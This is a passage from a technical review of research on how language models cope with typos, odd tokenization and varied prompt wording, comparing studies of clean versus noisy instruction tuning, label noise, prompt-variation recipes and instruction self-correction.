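Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, kept the spelling correct and changed only how words were split into tokens. A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a word. "Cat" might normally be one token, but it can also be split into "c" and "at". The researchers split words either into smaller pieces chosen at random or into single characters. The models had not seen such splits in training.

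Three tuned models were tested on 20 benchmarks. Retention is the score with unusual tokens as a percentage of the normal score, or 100% minus the relative drop.

| Tuned model | Average retention, random split | Average retention, single characters | GSM8K maths score, normal split | GSM8K maths score, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 | 70.3 |
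| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 | 50.8 |

Qwen handled unfamiliar tokens very well. OLMo lost almost a third of its maths score when text was split into tokens at random, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee tolerance of unfamiliar tokens. The models that scored higher on normal text also kept more of their performance when the tokens were unfamiliar.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for the training stage at which the tolerance appears. They compared the base, instruction-tuned, preference-tuned and final versions of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3, a set of models built on Llama 3.1. Each version answered general requests split into single characters. The researchers scored spelling by the share of words in the reply found in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. They also used a grammar checker and a language model that compared replies.

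The best spelling score of any base model was 0.317. One base model, asked for a recipe, began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". The reply later mentioned guests at home, as the request had, so the model had understood at least some of the request. Much of the improvement came with instruction tuning, before preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Why tuning helped

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model several times, changing one feature of the training each time. With ordinary instruction tuning, the spelling score on single-character prompts was 0.786.

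Two changes to instruction tuning preserved the model's tolerance of typos. One trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the response. The other replaced the chat template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer".

Two other changes sharply lowered the spelling score. It fell to 0.070 when the researchers joined the instruction and response with nothing to separate them, and to 0.181 when they kept the template but filled both turns with parts of a single response. The model apparently needs examples in which a response answers a separate prompt, with some marker between the two.

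The proposed explanation is that base and tuned models both understand the oddly split words but treat them as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to write a fluent response whatever the prompt looks like.

Two small tests with Llama 3.1 8B support this. In the first, the models had to repeat a word given to them as single characters. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the models saw a misspelled word and the correct word split into characters, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models could usually read a word split into characters, but they could barely distinguish it from a misspelled one.

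This gives some support to the view that clean examples are enough, because a model learned to answer prompts with very abnormal tokens from tuning on text with only normal ones. But the prompts still contained every letter in the right order. A typo removes or changes some of that information, and the experiment doesn't show whether clean tuning helps a model recover it.

### Inside the model

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to misspelling itself and not just to the extra tokens that a typo creates. They compared three versions of each definition: one correct, one with a typo, and one spelled correctly but split into as many tokens as the version with the typo ("y" and "oung" instead of "you" and "neg"). Each neuron's score was

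typo score = average activity with the typo − the higher of its average activities in the two correct versions

A neuron that reacts only to broken-up words gets a score near zero. The researchers called the highest-scoring neurons typo neurons.

All the models studied, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had more in their late layers. Earlier research suggests that early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers use the wider context and late layers turn the result back into tokens. If so, models may repair typos at several points. In Gemma 2, typo neurons in the first part of the middle layers were more active when the model answered correctly despite a typo than when the typo caused a wrong answer.

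The study also examined attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. The heads that changed behaviour most in response to typos spread their attention more widely, possibly to use context from the rest of the sentence. Switching off these heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%. But switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 33%, so these heads mattered less than others.

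These experiments suggest that models handle typos with much of the same machinery they use for ordinary language. If so, a short period of tuning on clean prompts would be unlikely to erase their ability to handle typos without also affecting their ordinary language ability. But Tsuji and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones, so their results can't show whether tuning weakens this machinery.

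### Fluent answers and correct answers

The two main studies are compatible because they measured different things. Suppose a maths question begins "Mia had 12 pens and lost 3", and a typo turns "lost" into "list". A model might reply, "Mia has 12 pens, and she lists 3 of them, so she still has 12." This reply would do very well on the spelling score because its spelling and grammar are correct, but it would fail a maths test because the answer should be 9.

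The results for OLMo 2 show a similar gap. Zheng and colleagues had a language model compare OLMo's replies to normal and randomly split chat requests. The replies to the split requests scored 47.9, where 50 would mean a tie, but OLMo's accuracy fell by 23 points on maths problems split in the same way. A user who judged the model by its chat replies could easily miss the problem.

The prompts in the MulTypo study also usually contained three examples with correctly spelled answers, which a base model could imitate, and most words in the prompts were intact at a typo rate of 10%. In the tokenization study, Zheng and colleagues gave base models no such examples and split every word into characters. Instruction tuning would help most in that situation, because the base model had only the strange prompt to imitate.

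Tuned models have long relied on examples. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tuned T5, an older language model, on more than 1,400 tasks and then damaged the instructions for new tasks. These are the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Instruction | No examples | Two correct examples |
|---|---|---|
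| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 |
| Common words removed | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| Words in random order | 8.6 | 41.5 |
| Instruction for a different task | 1.2 | 28.3 |

When Gu and colleagues scrambled the instruction, the model lost 79% of its score without examples but only 11% with two. In MulTypo, going from no examples to five left the loss from typos almost unchanged. Examples probably helped with scrambled instructions because they showed the model what the task was. MulTypo puts the typos in the question, and solved examples of other questions can't reveal its original wording.

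### Why released models can't settle the question

A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, but clean data is only one part of the post-training that separates them. Learning a chat format or practising many tasks could also change how a model handles typos.

Instruction-tuning data is not always clean. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, was trained partly on WildChat prompts in users' own wording. It belongs to the generation after the OLMo models in the MulTypo study. Liu and colleagues suggest that current tuning methods favour clean prompts and may leave models underprepared for real input. They may be right, but they did not compare models whose tuning data differed in cleanliness.

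The missing comparison is with a noise-tuned model. Let D be the relative drop that typos cause. The harm done by clean prompts is

D for the clean-tuned model − D for the noise-tuned model

A released pair of models gives D for the base model and, at best, for a clean-tuned one. These invented cases show how misleading those two values can be.

| Case | D, base | D, clean-tuned | D, noise-tuned | Harm from clean prompts |
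|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| B | 30% | 40% | 40% | None |

In case A, tuning appears to have made the model more robust, but the clean prompts still did harm because messier ones would have helped more. In case B, the tuned model is less robust than its base model, but the cleanliness of the prompts isn't the cause.

Outsiders usually lack access even to the base versions of leading commercial models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing words or adding extra context to prompts hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as it hurt open models, while padding the prompt had less effect. It also found a continuing weakness in GPT-5, though testing that model with minimal reasoning may have lowered its scores. Post-training had not made either model immune to altered prompts, but these results don't show whether cleaner or messier training data would have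 changed the outcome. Both models are older than the systems on sale in late 2026.

The small Llama experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to the right design, since they tuned the same base model repeatedly and changed one thing at a time. However, they varied the template and the structure of the examples, not the spelling of the prompts. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) alters the instructions, with changes such as shuffled and inserted words.

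## What happens when errors are added to the training instructions

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, by Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, compares models fine-tuned on clean instructions with models fine-tuned on instructions containing errors. It uses four base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. On one reasoning test, clean tuning made the smaller Qwen model clearly worse at handling instructions with errors, and adding errors to half of its training instructions removed almost all of that harm. The other three models showed no such effect.

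### Six ways to damage an instruction

The training set had 122,806 examples: 52,002 from GPT4-Alpaca (the Alpaca prompts with answers by GPT-4), 55,793 from Super-Natural Instructions, which covers many language tasks, and 15,011 from Dolly. The researchers damaged only the instructions. They left the target responses and any accompanying text, such as an article to summarise, intact. An invented instruction, "Write a short summary of the article below", shows the six kinds of damage.

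| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete common function words | Write short summary article |
| Shuffle 25% of the words | Write a article summary of the short below |
| Delete 25% of the words | Write a summary of the below |
| Replace 25% of the words | Write a brief summary of the book below |
| Insert 25% more words | Write a very short summary of the full article below |
| Misspell 25% of the words | Write a shrot summary of the artcle below |

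BERT, an older language model, chose which words to substitute or insert based on the context. Some of the errors change what the instruction asks for, as "book" does here.

Alajrami and colleagues made five versions of the training set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged. They used six kinds of damage in equal shares, so even in the most damaged version only about one instruction in six contained added spelling errors. They tuned each model on each version with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. They then damaged the instructions in three benchmarks in the same ways and proportions.

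### One model that clean tuning harmed

The effect was clearest on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks, when the models saw three solved examples and reasoned step by step. These are the scores when every test instruction was damaged.

| Model | Untuned | Clean-tuned | Tuned with half of the instructions damaged | Tuned with all instructions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
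| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

On undamaged instructions, Qwen 7B scored 66.7 untuned, 66.8 after clean tuning and 67.0 after tuning with half of the instructions damaged. Relative to these scores, its performance on damaged instructions was 17.7%, 24.3% and 18.2% lower, so tuning on clean prompts increased the drop by about 6 percentage points. A benchmark with only undamaged instructions would not have shown this, because the three scores are nearly identical.

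For the other three models, clean tuning raised the score on damaged instructions by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Damaging some or all of the training instructions then changed that score by at most 0.7 points in either direction.

Even for Qwen 7B, the harm depended on how the model answered. When it answered BBH questions without reasoning first, clean tuning raised its score on fully damaged instructions from 14.5 to 43.2. Tuning with half the instructions damaged gave 41.9, and tuning with all of them damaged gave 42.1, so the damaged training data brought no benefit. The untuned score probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than a lack of ability. Qwen 72B, for example, scored 26.4 on undamaged questions without reasoning first and 82.7 with it.

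Chance may also account for part of the 4-point gap. Alajrami and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs, but those for undamaged MMLU questions are 0.0, which suggests that the runs repeated only the test, not the training. Llama 8B's scores on undamaged BBH questions go up and down as the share of damaged training instructions rises, from 63.0 to 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2. If two trained models can differ by 3 points for no obvious reason, a 4-point gap in one model is weaker evidence than it looks. However, Qwen 7B's scores on fully damaged instructions rise fairly smoothly, from 50.6 to 52.4 and 54.8, before levelling off at 54.7 and 53.8.

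On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, most differences between clean-tuned and noise-tuned models are a few tenths of a point. Llama 70B was an exception, scoring 71.4 after clean tuning and 72.8 after training only on damaged instructions, when the prompt included five examples and every test instruction was damaged. Its score on undamaged questions also rose, from 78.1 to 78.6, so part of the improvement was general.

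The results on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, make little sense. Clean-tuned Qwen 7B scored 80.6 with no damage, 12.6 with a quarter of the test instructions damaged, then 24.5, 34.6 and 44.6 as the share rose to 100%. All the other models, tuned or not, follow the same pattern. More damage can't plausibly make maths problems easier. The scores rise almost in proportion to the share of damaged questions, as if the undamaged ones were all marked wrong, which may point to a fault in the scoring. Until someone explains the pattern, these results are not evidence for or against damaged training data.

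### Why scrambled instructions do so little harm

In a separate test, Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 8B on GPT4-Alpaca with the words in every instruction shuffled. The model scored 62.3 on undamaged BBH questions, compared with 60.9 after tuning on the original instructions. They suggest that a model can often infer the task from the rest of the example. For instance, it can infer that the task is summarization from a long article followed by a short summary, even when the instruction is gibberish.

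Earlier work supports this. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) describes experiments that removed the task descriptions from training data, leaving only the list of allowed answers for classification tasks and nothing for free-text tasks. Models trained on this data did almost as well as models trained on the full descriptions. Much of the benefit of instruction tuning seems to have come from learning what answers look like.

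Damaged instructions do little harm, but training on them may not give a model much practice in reading damaged text if it can learn the task while largely ignoring the instruction. A typical chat prompt has no separate article or list of options to work from, so a model that ignores the prompt's wording can't answer it.

Llama 70B, tuned only on damaged instructions, still failed on some damaged versions of a BBH question that asked it to pick the sentence with the correct adjective order. It answered correctly when the question contained misspellings or lacked function words, but failed when "following" replaced "correct" and also when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. These are single examples, but they fit the explanation that training can help a model recover a word from its remaining letters, though not a word that is no longer there.

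### Heavier noise, and more of it

Tao and colleagues replaced random characters, rather than whole words, in some of the training prompts. They kept the correct answers and compared the result with ordinary tuning on clean prompts. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They tested the models on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, and SST-2, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative.

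The table gives the noise-tuned model's accuracy minus the clean-tuned model's, in points, as the share of wrong characters in the test prompts rises.

| Model and test | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG News | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, AG News | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, SST-2 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |

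Accuracy on clean text fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four comparisons, though Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved. In those two, the noise-tuned model was also worse at every noise level below 30%. The gains of up to 19 points that they highlight come from extremely damaged text. If each character has a 30% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word stays intact only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 5%, the lightest noise tested, 77% of such words stay intact, and noise tuning lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons. Peters and Martins found far less damage in Reddit posts than 5% noise causes.

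Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The clean-tuned models' scores on AG News sometimes rose by a point or two when the noise increased, which is a sign of how much these measurements vary.

Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of already-trained models on pairs of clean and noisy text. The noise measure seemed to improve, but accuracy on tasks fell to nearly zero. When they made the learning rate (the size of each update) ten times smaller, the models kept their accuracy on clean text and gained 5 to 8 points on SST-2, except for those that were already robust, which gained nothing.

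They conclude from this that noise should be added during instruction tuning, not after it. However, their 7-billion-parameter model had finished instruction tuning before they trained it on noisy prompts, and it did not collapse. The collapse may have been due more to the size of the updates, or to training on pairs of texts instead of prompts and answers, than to the timing.

### Wrong answers do far more damage than misspelled questions

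Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, compared errors in prompts with errors in answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) separately on each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. The training sets had 20,000 examples for translation and 10,000 for each of the other tasks.

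The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples in one of three ways. They replaced correct answers with wrong ones, added typos to about 10% of the words in the input, or added grammatical errors such as "they was" to about 15%. The models learned to predict only the answers, as in ordinary instruction tuning. The table shows the results with 40% of the examples corrupted, measured by accuracy for reviews, overlap with the correct answer for questions, and BLEU for translation.

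| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typos | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.33 | 75.51 | 90.91 | 91.41 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.41 | 57.72 | 94.21 | 94.33 |
| Reviews | Llama 2 | 94.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 | 93.81 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.51 | 31.58 | 43.97 | 35.72 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.00 | 49.72 | 69.62 | 70.63 |
| Questions | Llama 2 | 85.72 | 73.93 | 83.71 | 86.53 |
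| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.08 | 1.84 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.80 | 42.68 | 44.48 | 44.18 |
| Translation | Llama 2 | 51.95 | 50.37 | 52.04 | 52.66 |

Wrong answers lowered all nine scores, in one case by almost 37 points. Typos and grammatical errors mostly changed the scores by less than a point. The one large change was GPT-2's jump to 43.97 on questions. It scored 35.28 and 34.93 at the two lower levels of typos, so the jump is probably a fluke or a mistake.

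Typos in the training instructions raised the score in 12 of the 27 comparisons and lowered it in 15, which contradicts Li and Sen's statement that typos mostly improved results. It is safer to conclude that typos in this amount made no consistent difference. All the test inputs were clean, so the study shows how noisy training affects performance on clean prompts but not whether it helps on noisy ones.

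Other studies find the same asymmetry. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on lower-quality machine-made translations. The poor text caused problems when the model was trained to produce it, especially in languages that were common in pretraining. *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (2024) tested small models on training data with errors only in the outputs. Most of the models learned to reproduce structural patterns such as flipped words, but later tuning on clean data largely removed this behavior.

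*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that noisy data also harms reinforcement learning, lowering accuracy by 8% to 10% compared with clean data. Training on the noisy data worked no better than rewarding only the format of the answers.

### Changes inside the network

To see where the damage occurs, Li and Sen compared the internal activity of clean-tuned and noise-tuned models layer by layer. Their similarity score equals 1 when two models arrange the same test examples in the same way. Clean-tuned models that differed only in random seed scored at least 0.89. For models tuned on noisy data, Li and Sen cite values between 0.11 and 0.42.

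Wrong answers caused the largest changes, mostly in later layers, where the models hold more of the information needed for the task. Attention to earlier tokens changed little, so the models apparently processed the input in much the same way but learned to produce different answers from it. A model's internal representation of an example can also change without changing the final answer. For Qwen2 on reviews, with 40% of the labels wrong, the last layer's similarity was 0.61 for examples whose prediction stayed the same and 0.26 for those whose prediction changed.

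Typos in a prompt have a different internal effect. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos. It processed text one character at a time, so typos couldn't change how words split into tokens. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. When every word contained a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than for clean text. The extra features had no basis in the story, and the researchers call them spurious.

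Unusually for a language model, this toy model had essentially no exposure to typos, yet it could still learn to handle them. It learned best from the samples that produced the most unusual activity inside it. Training on the top 30% of samples by that measure gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom 10%, and reached a comparable loss in two-thirds of the training steps. If larger models behave similarly, it could matter which examples a developer adds errors to, as well as how many.

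### Dose

Errors in answers do more harm as their share grows. In Li and Sen's review task, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.41 to 90.71, 81.62 and 57.72 as the share of wrong labels rose to 20%, 30% and 40%. In the reinforcement learning study, the loss grew from 1.5% to 9.8% as the share of noisy data rose.

The fall is steep partly because wrong labels shrink the model's margin between the right and wrong answers. If 40% of positive reviews are labeled negative, a model that learned the frequencies exactly would give "positive" a probability of 0.6 and still answer correctly. But the margin over "negative" would shrink from 1 to 0.2, so small differences in training could make the model answer incorrectly. When Li and Sen trained Llama 2 with 40% of the labels wrong, using three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Single runs at that level of noise are therefore unreliable,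 including those in their main table.

Li and Sen's choice of which examples to mislabel probably made the results worse than ordinary labelling mistakes would. With 40% of the labels wrong, GPT-2 scored 75.5% when they mislabelled the examples with the most influence on training, and 82.3% when they picked examples at random. Real mistakes also tend to follow patterns, such as confusion between similar categories. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) points out that Li and Sen did not vary the structure of the wrong labels.

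No comparable curve links the share of damaged training instructions to performance. Qwen 7B gained most on BBH when half of its training instructions were damaged, and damaging more made little difference. Llama 70B did best on MMLU when all of its training instructions were damaged. These results do not support a general rule about what share to damage.

### Model size

Alajrami and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more consistently, but their results are mixed. The smaller Qwen model had the largest gain on BBH, while the larger one gained almost nothing. On MMLU, however, Llama 70B gained more than Llama 8B. Li and Sen found that wrong answers hurt smaller models more on reviews and translation but hurt larger ones more on questions. Their three models come from different families and generations, so they differ in more than size.

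A model's room for improvement may matter more than its size. Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typos. Raising the share of words with typos to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points. The drops at 5% are surprisingly large for so few errors, and they suggest that some commercial models of 2024 and 2025 had room for improvement.

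### Errors that were not in the training data

Qwen 7B was trained on a general mixture of instructions, so its gain on BBH carried over to new tasks. But Alajrami and colleagues damaged the test instructions in the same six ways as the training instructions, so the gain could shrink or disappear with other kinds of errors. This often happened with the older translation systems that Belinkov and Bisk trained on one kind of typo and tested on another.

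Tao and colleagues found some signs that training on one kind of noise helps models handle another. They continued training a group of language models on text with either character noise or word noise. Both kinds of training reduced the average shift in next-token probabilities caused by 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. However, they compared these models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training on clean text, so the additional training alone might explain some of the improvement.

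Their results for embedding models were less encouraging. When they trained BERT to represent sentences, adding character errors helped only with character errors. A mixture of character, word and keyboard errors worked about as well against character errors and kept the model's tolerance of missing words. A mixture is therefore the safer choice when developers don't know what errors to expect.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a fairer test of transfer, in which models were trained on paraphrased instructions and tested on typos, substituted words, random strings and paraphrases in several languages. Accuracy averaged 2.5% higher than after the same kind of continued instruction tuning without the paper's method. Transfer to new tasks may be harder. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested two methods that explicitly train a model to treat different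 wordings of a request alike. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the methods worked as intended in training, but the effect largely failed to carry over to unseen tasks.

Alajrami, Tao, Li and their colleagues all generated their errors with programs. The missing test is one on errors collected from users.

### The cost on clean prompts

Training on damaged instructions lowered the scores of Alajrami's models very little on clean prompts. The largest loss on MMLU and BBH compared with clean tuning was 0.8 points, and several scores rose. Results for toxicity and truthfulness, also measured on clean prompts, varied by model. Three of the four models gave more truthful and informative answers after training only on damaged instructions, but Qwen 7B did best on that test with no tuning.

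The larger losses in Tao's study may be due to the type of errors added. Alajrami and colleagues left the text accompanying each instruction intact, while random character noise can destroy the words needed for classification. A model trained on such text may learn to give less weight to details that are accurate in clean prompts.

Whether a loss on clean prompts is worth accepting depends on how common the noisy ones are. On AG News, the noise-tuned 7-billion-parameter model lost 4 points on clean text and gained 5 on text with 30% of its characters wrong. Suppose a share s of prompts is that noisy and the rest are clean. Noise tuning then raises average accuracy only if

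5s > 4(1 − s)

or s > 4/9, about 44%. No ordinary chat service receives anything like that much garbled text. The same model on SST-2 lost nothing on clean text, so any amount of noise would have justified the training.

Developers can also avoid the trade-off by leaving the training data unchanged and repairing the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested several methods with Llama 3 and Flan-T5. Having a model clean up damaged instructions produced substantially larger gains, on average, than the other methods they tried, including supervised training.

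## Varied wording in training or correction at the time of use

Many real prompts contain no typos but still differ from the training data. One user writes in clipped fragments, another sends two courteous paragraphs, and a third pastes in a quiz question with numbered instead of lettered options. A developer can prepare a model for this by varying the wording, tone and layout of its training prompts. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and tidy each prompt before the model answers. Varied training costs money once, while tidying adds a cost to every request but also works on a model already in service.

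### Writing to a chatbot and writing to a person

Companies often build customer-service chatbots from old transcripts of customers talking to human agents. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, checked whether customers write to chatbots in the same way. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. There was no significant difference in how informative, clear or emotional the messages were.

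Zhang and Yu then tested whether this difference in style matters for intent detection, where a model reads a customer's first message and picks what the customer wants from a fixed list. The training data was 13,000 messages to human agents, and the test data was 1,357 messages to chatbots. They made two new versions of each training message by

1. having Claude score its grammar, politeness and vocabulary,
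2. setting each target score one point lower for a terse version and one point higher for a polished one, within the 1–5 scale, and
3. having Claude rewrite the message to match the targets without changing its meaning.

In their example, a polite request for help with a trip becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on each version. For privacy reasons they published only relative changes in accuracy.

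| Training messages | Test messages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Baseline |
| Terse only | Original | −2.6% |
| Polished only | Original | −1.8% |
| Original, terse and polished | Original | +2.9% |
| Original | Rewritten in the style of messages to people | −1.9% |

Training on terse messages hurt performance, which is surprising because chatbot users write tersely. The rewrites may have exaggerated that style. They scored 15.8% lower for grammar than the originals, about three times the gap in grammar scores between real messages to people and real messages to chatbots.

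Zhang and Yu credit the gain from the combined data to its variety, but its size may also have contributed. The dataset joins all three versions, so the model had many more examples, and the study has no comparison with an equally large dataset in one style. The mixture also wasn't evenly balanced. Equal parts would have scored about 14% above the originals for grammar, but the published figure is 35%, so polished messages probably made up most of the data.

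For the last row of the table, Claude scored each incoming message and left it unchanged if all three scores were above 2. Otherwise it rewrote the message to match a style drawn at random from the messages to human agents. Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting removed small cues about what the customer wanted. The drop in accuracy is also small enough that it could be partly due to chance. If the baseline accuracy was 80%, a relative fall of 1.9% is about 20 messages out of 1,357.

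### NVIDIA's recipe for varied prompts

Early versions of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open language models, gave noticeably different results when the same test questions came with different instructions. In *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, a note that NVIDIA published in May 2026, Nathawani gives an example in which accuracy was 82% with "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?" The largest swings were 15 points. Nathawani blames training data in which every multiple-choice question began and ended with the same instructions.

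The recipe varies those instructions and leaves the questions alone:

1. Researchers write five opening lines and ten answer formats, such as putting the chosen letter in double brackets. Each format comes with a search pattern that lets a program find the answer.
2. A program randomly chooses a sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area and order of parts, which allows 3,240 combinations.
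3. A language model writes a new opening and a new format instruction to suit those choices, and arranges them around a gap for the question.
4. The model then judges the results. It checks, among other things, that the format instruction still fits its search pattern. Between 15% and 20% of the prompts fail at least one of the pass-or-fail checks.
5. Another program puts existing training questions into the gaps. It gives 25% of them one standard prompt and the other 75% a randomly chosen variant.

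The method takes little extra work, since about 1,000 generated prompts can serve a million training examples, and it adds no computation when the model answers users. The main risk is using the standard prompt too often or too rarely. According to Nathawani, a model that gets the standard prompt 90% of the time stays sensitive to wording, and one that gets it only 5% of the time doesn't learn the standard format well enough. Also, if a format instruction doesn't match the pattern used by the automatic check, the model can follow the instruction correctly and still fail the check.

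In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report that NVIDIA used the recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano and that variation across phrasings fell by roughly half on two sets of difficult knowledge questions, competition mathematics and a coding test. Their case study doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the varied prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes other measures with the same aim, including paraphrased science questions in instruction tuning and further changes of wording and format in reinforcement learning. The reduction therefore can't be attributed entirely to the 25/75 mixture.

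The recipe also covers only tidy kinds of variety. Its five tones are formal, neutral, concise, encouraging and strict, and none resembles the way a hurried or confused user writes. The quality checks could narrow the range further. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering synthetic data can remove rare or dialect-specific cases.

### Whether varied training carries over

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared training on one wording per dataset with training on several, a kind of comparison missing from NVIDIA's account. They tuned four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task that were not in the training data. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer.

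Training on varied wording helped the small models most on the test wording they handled worst. When the wording varied between batches but not within them, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on its worst wording, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 0.308 to 0.449. Longer training on a single wording didn't match these scores, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. But for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, several of the methods significantly lowered the score on the worst wording. Under every method tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance.

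The order of the training data also mattered. A model updates its parameters after each batch, a small group of training examples. When a batch contained every wording of the same example, the wordings pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. Using only one wording in each batch gave the most reliable improvement on the worst wordings and requires no extra computation.

Training on varied layouts did even less in *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed only features such as capital letters, separators, spacing and option labels, using the types of change from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and measured spread, which is a model's accuracy with its best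 layout minus its accuracy with its worst.

Their baseline was a prompt with two solved examples. A short round of further tuning on varied layouts made the models much more accurate than this baseline, but it significantly reduced the spread for only one of the eight models and increased it for another. When the training examples came from an unrelated dataset, accuracy fell below the baseline. NVIDIA varied its prompts throughout a far larger training run, which might explain its better result, but it is hard to know without a control model.

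### Correcting the instruction first

Agrawal and colleagues tested self-correction on instructions for three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They searched for the edits that hurt performance most, but left common function words and category names unchanged. The edits either misspelled words or replaced them, for example turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion".

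In the simplest method, the model receives the damaged instruction with a request to repair it and a few example repairs, then uses its corrected version for the task. Another version repeats the correction until the text stops changing, up to five times. The researchers also trained a corrector on 2,900 pairs of damaged and intact sequences.

The table shows the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the much smaller Flan-T5 Large.

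| Method | Drop, misspelled words | Drop, replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One correction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Repeated correction | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained corrector, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training to match internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Substituting more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

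Correction without special training removed about 80% of the damage from misspellings but only 28% of the damage from replaced words. Replaced words are harder to repair because nothing about "emotion" shows that it replaced "sentiment". The trained corrector did better on replaced words, though its training data came partly from PromptBench, the collection that also supplied the test instructions. Substituting predictable words made results worse, presumably because the most predictable instruction often isn't the original one.

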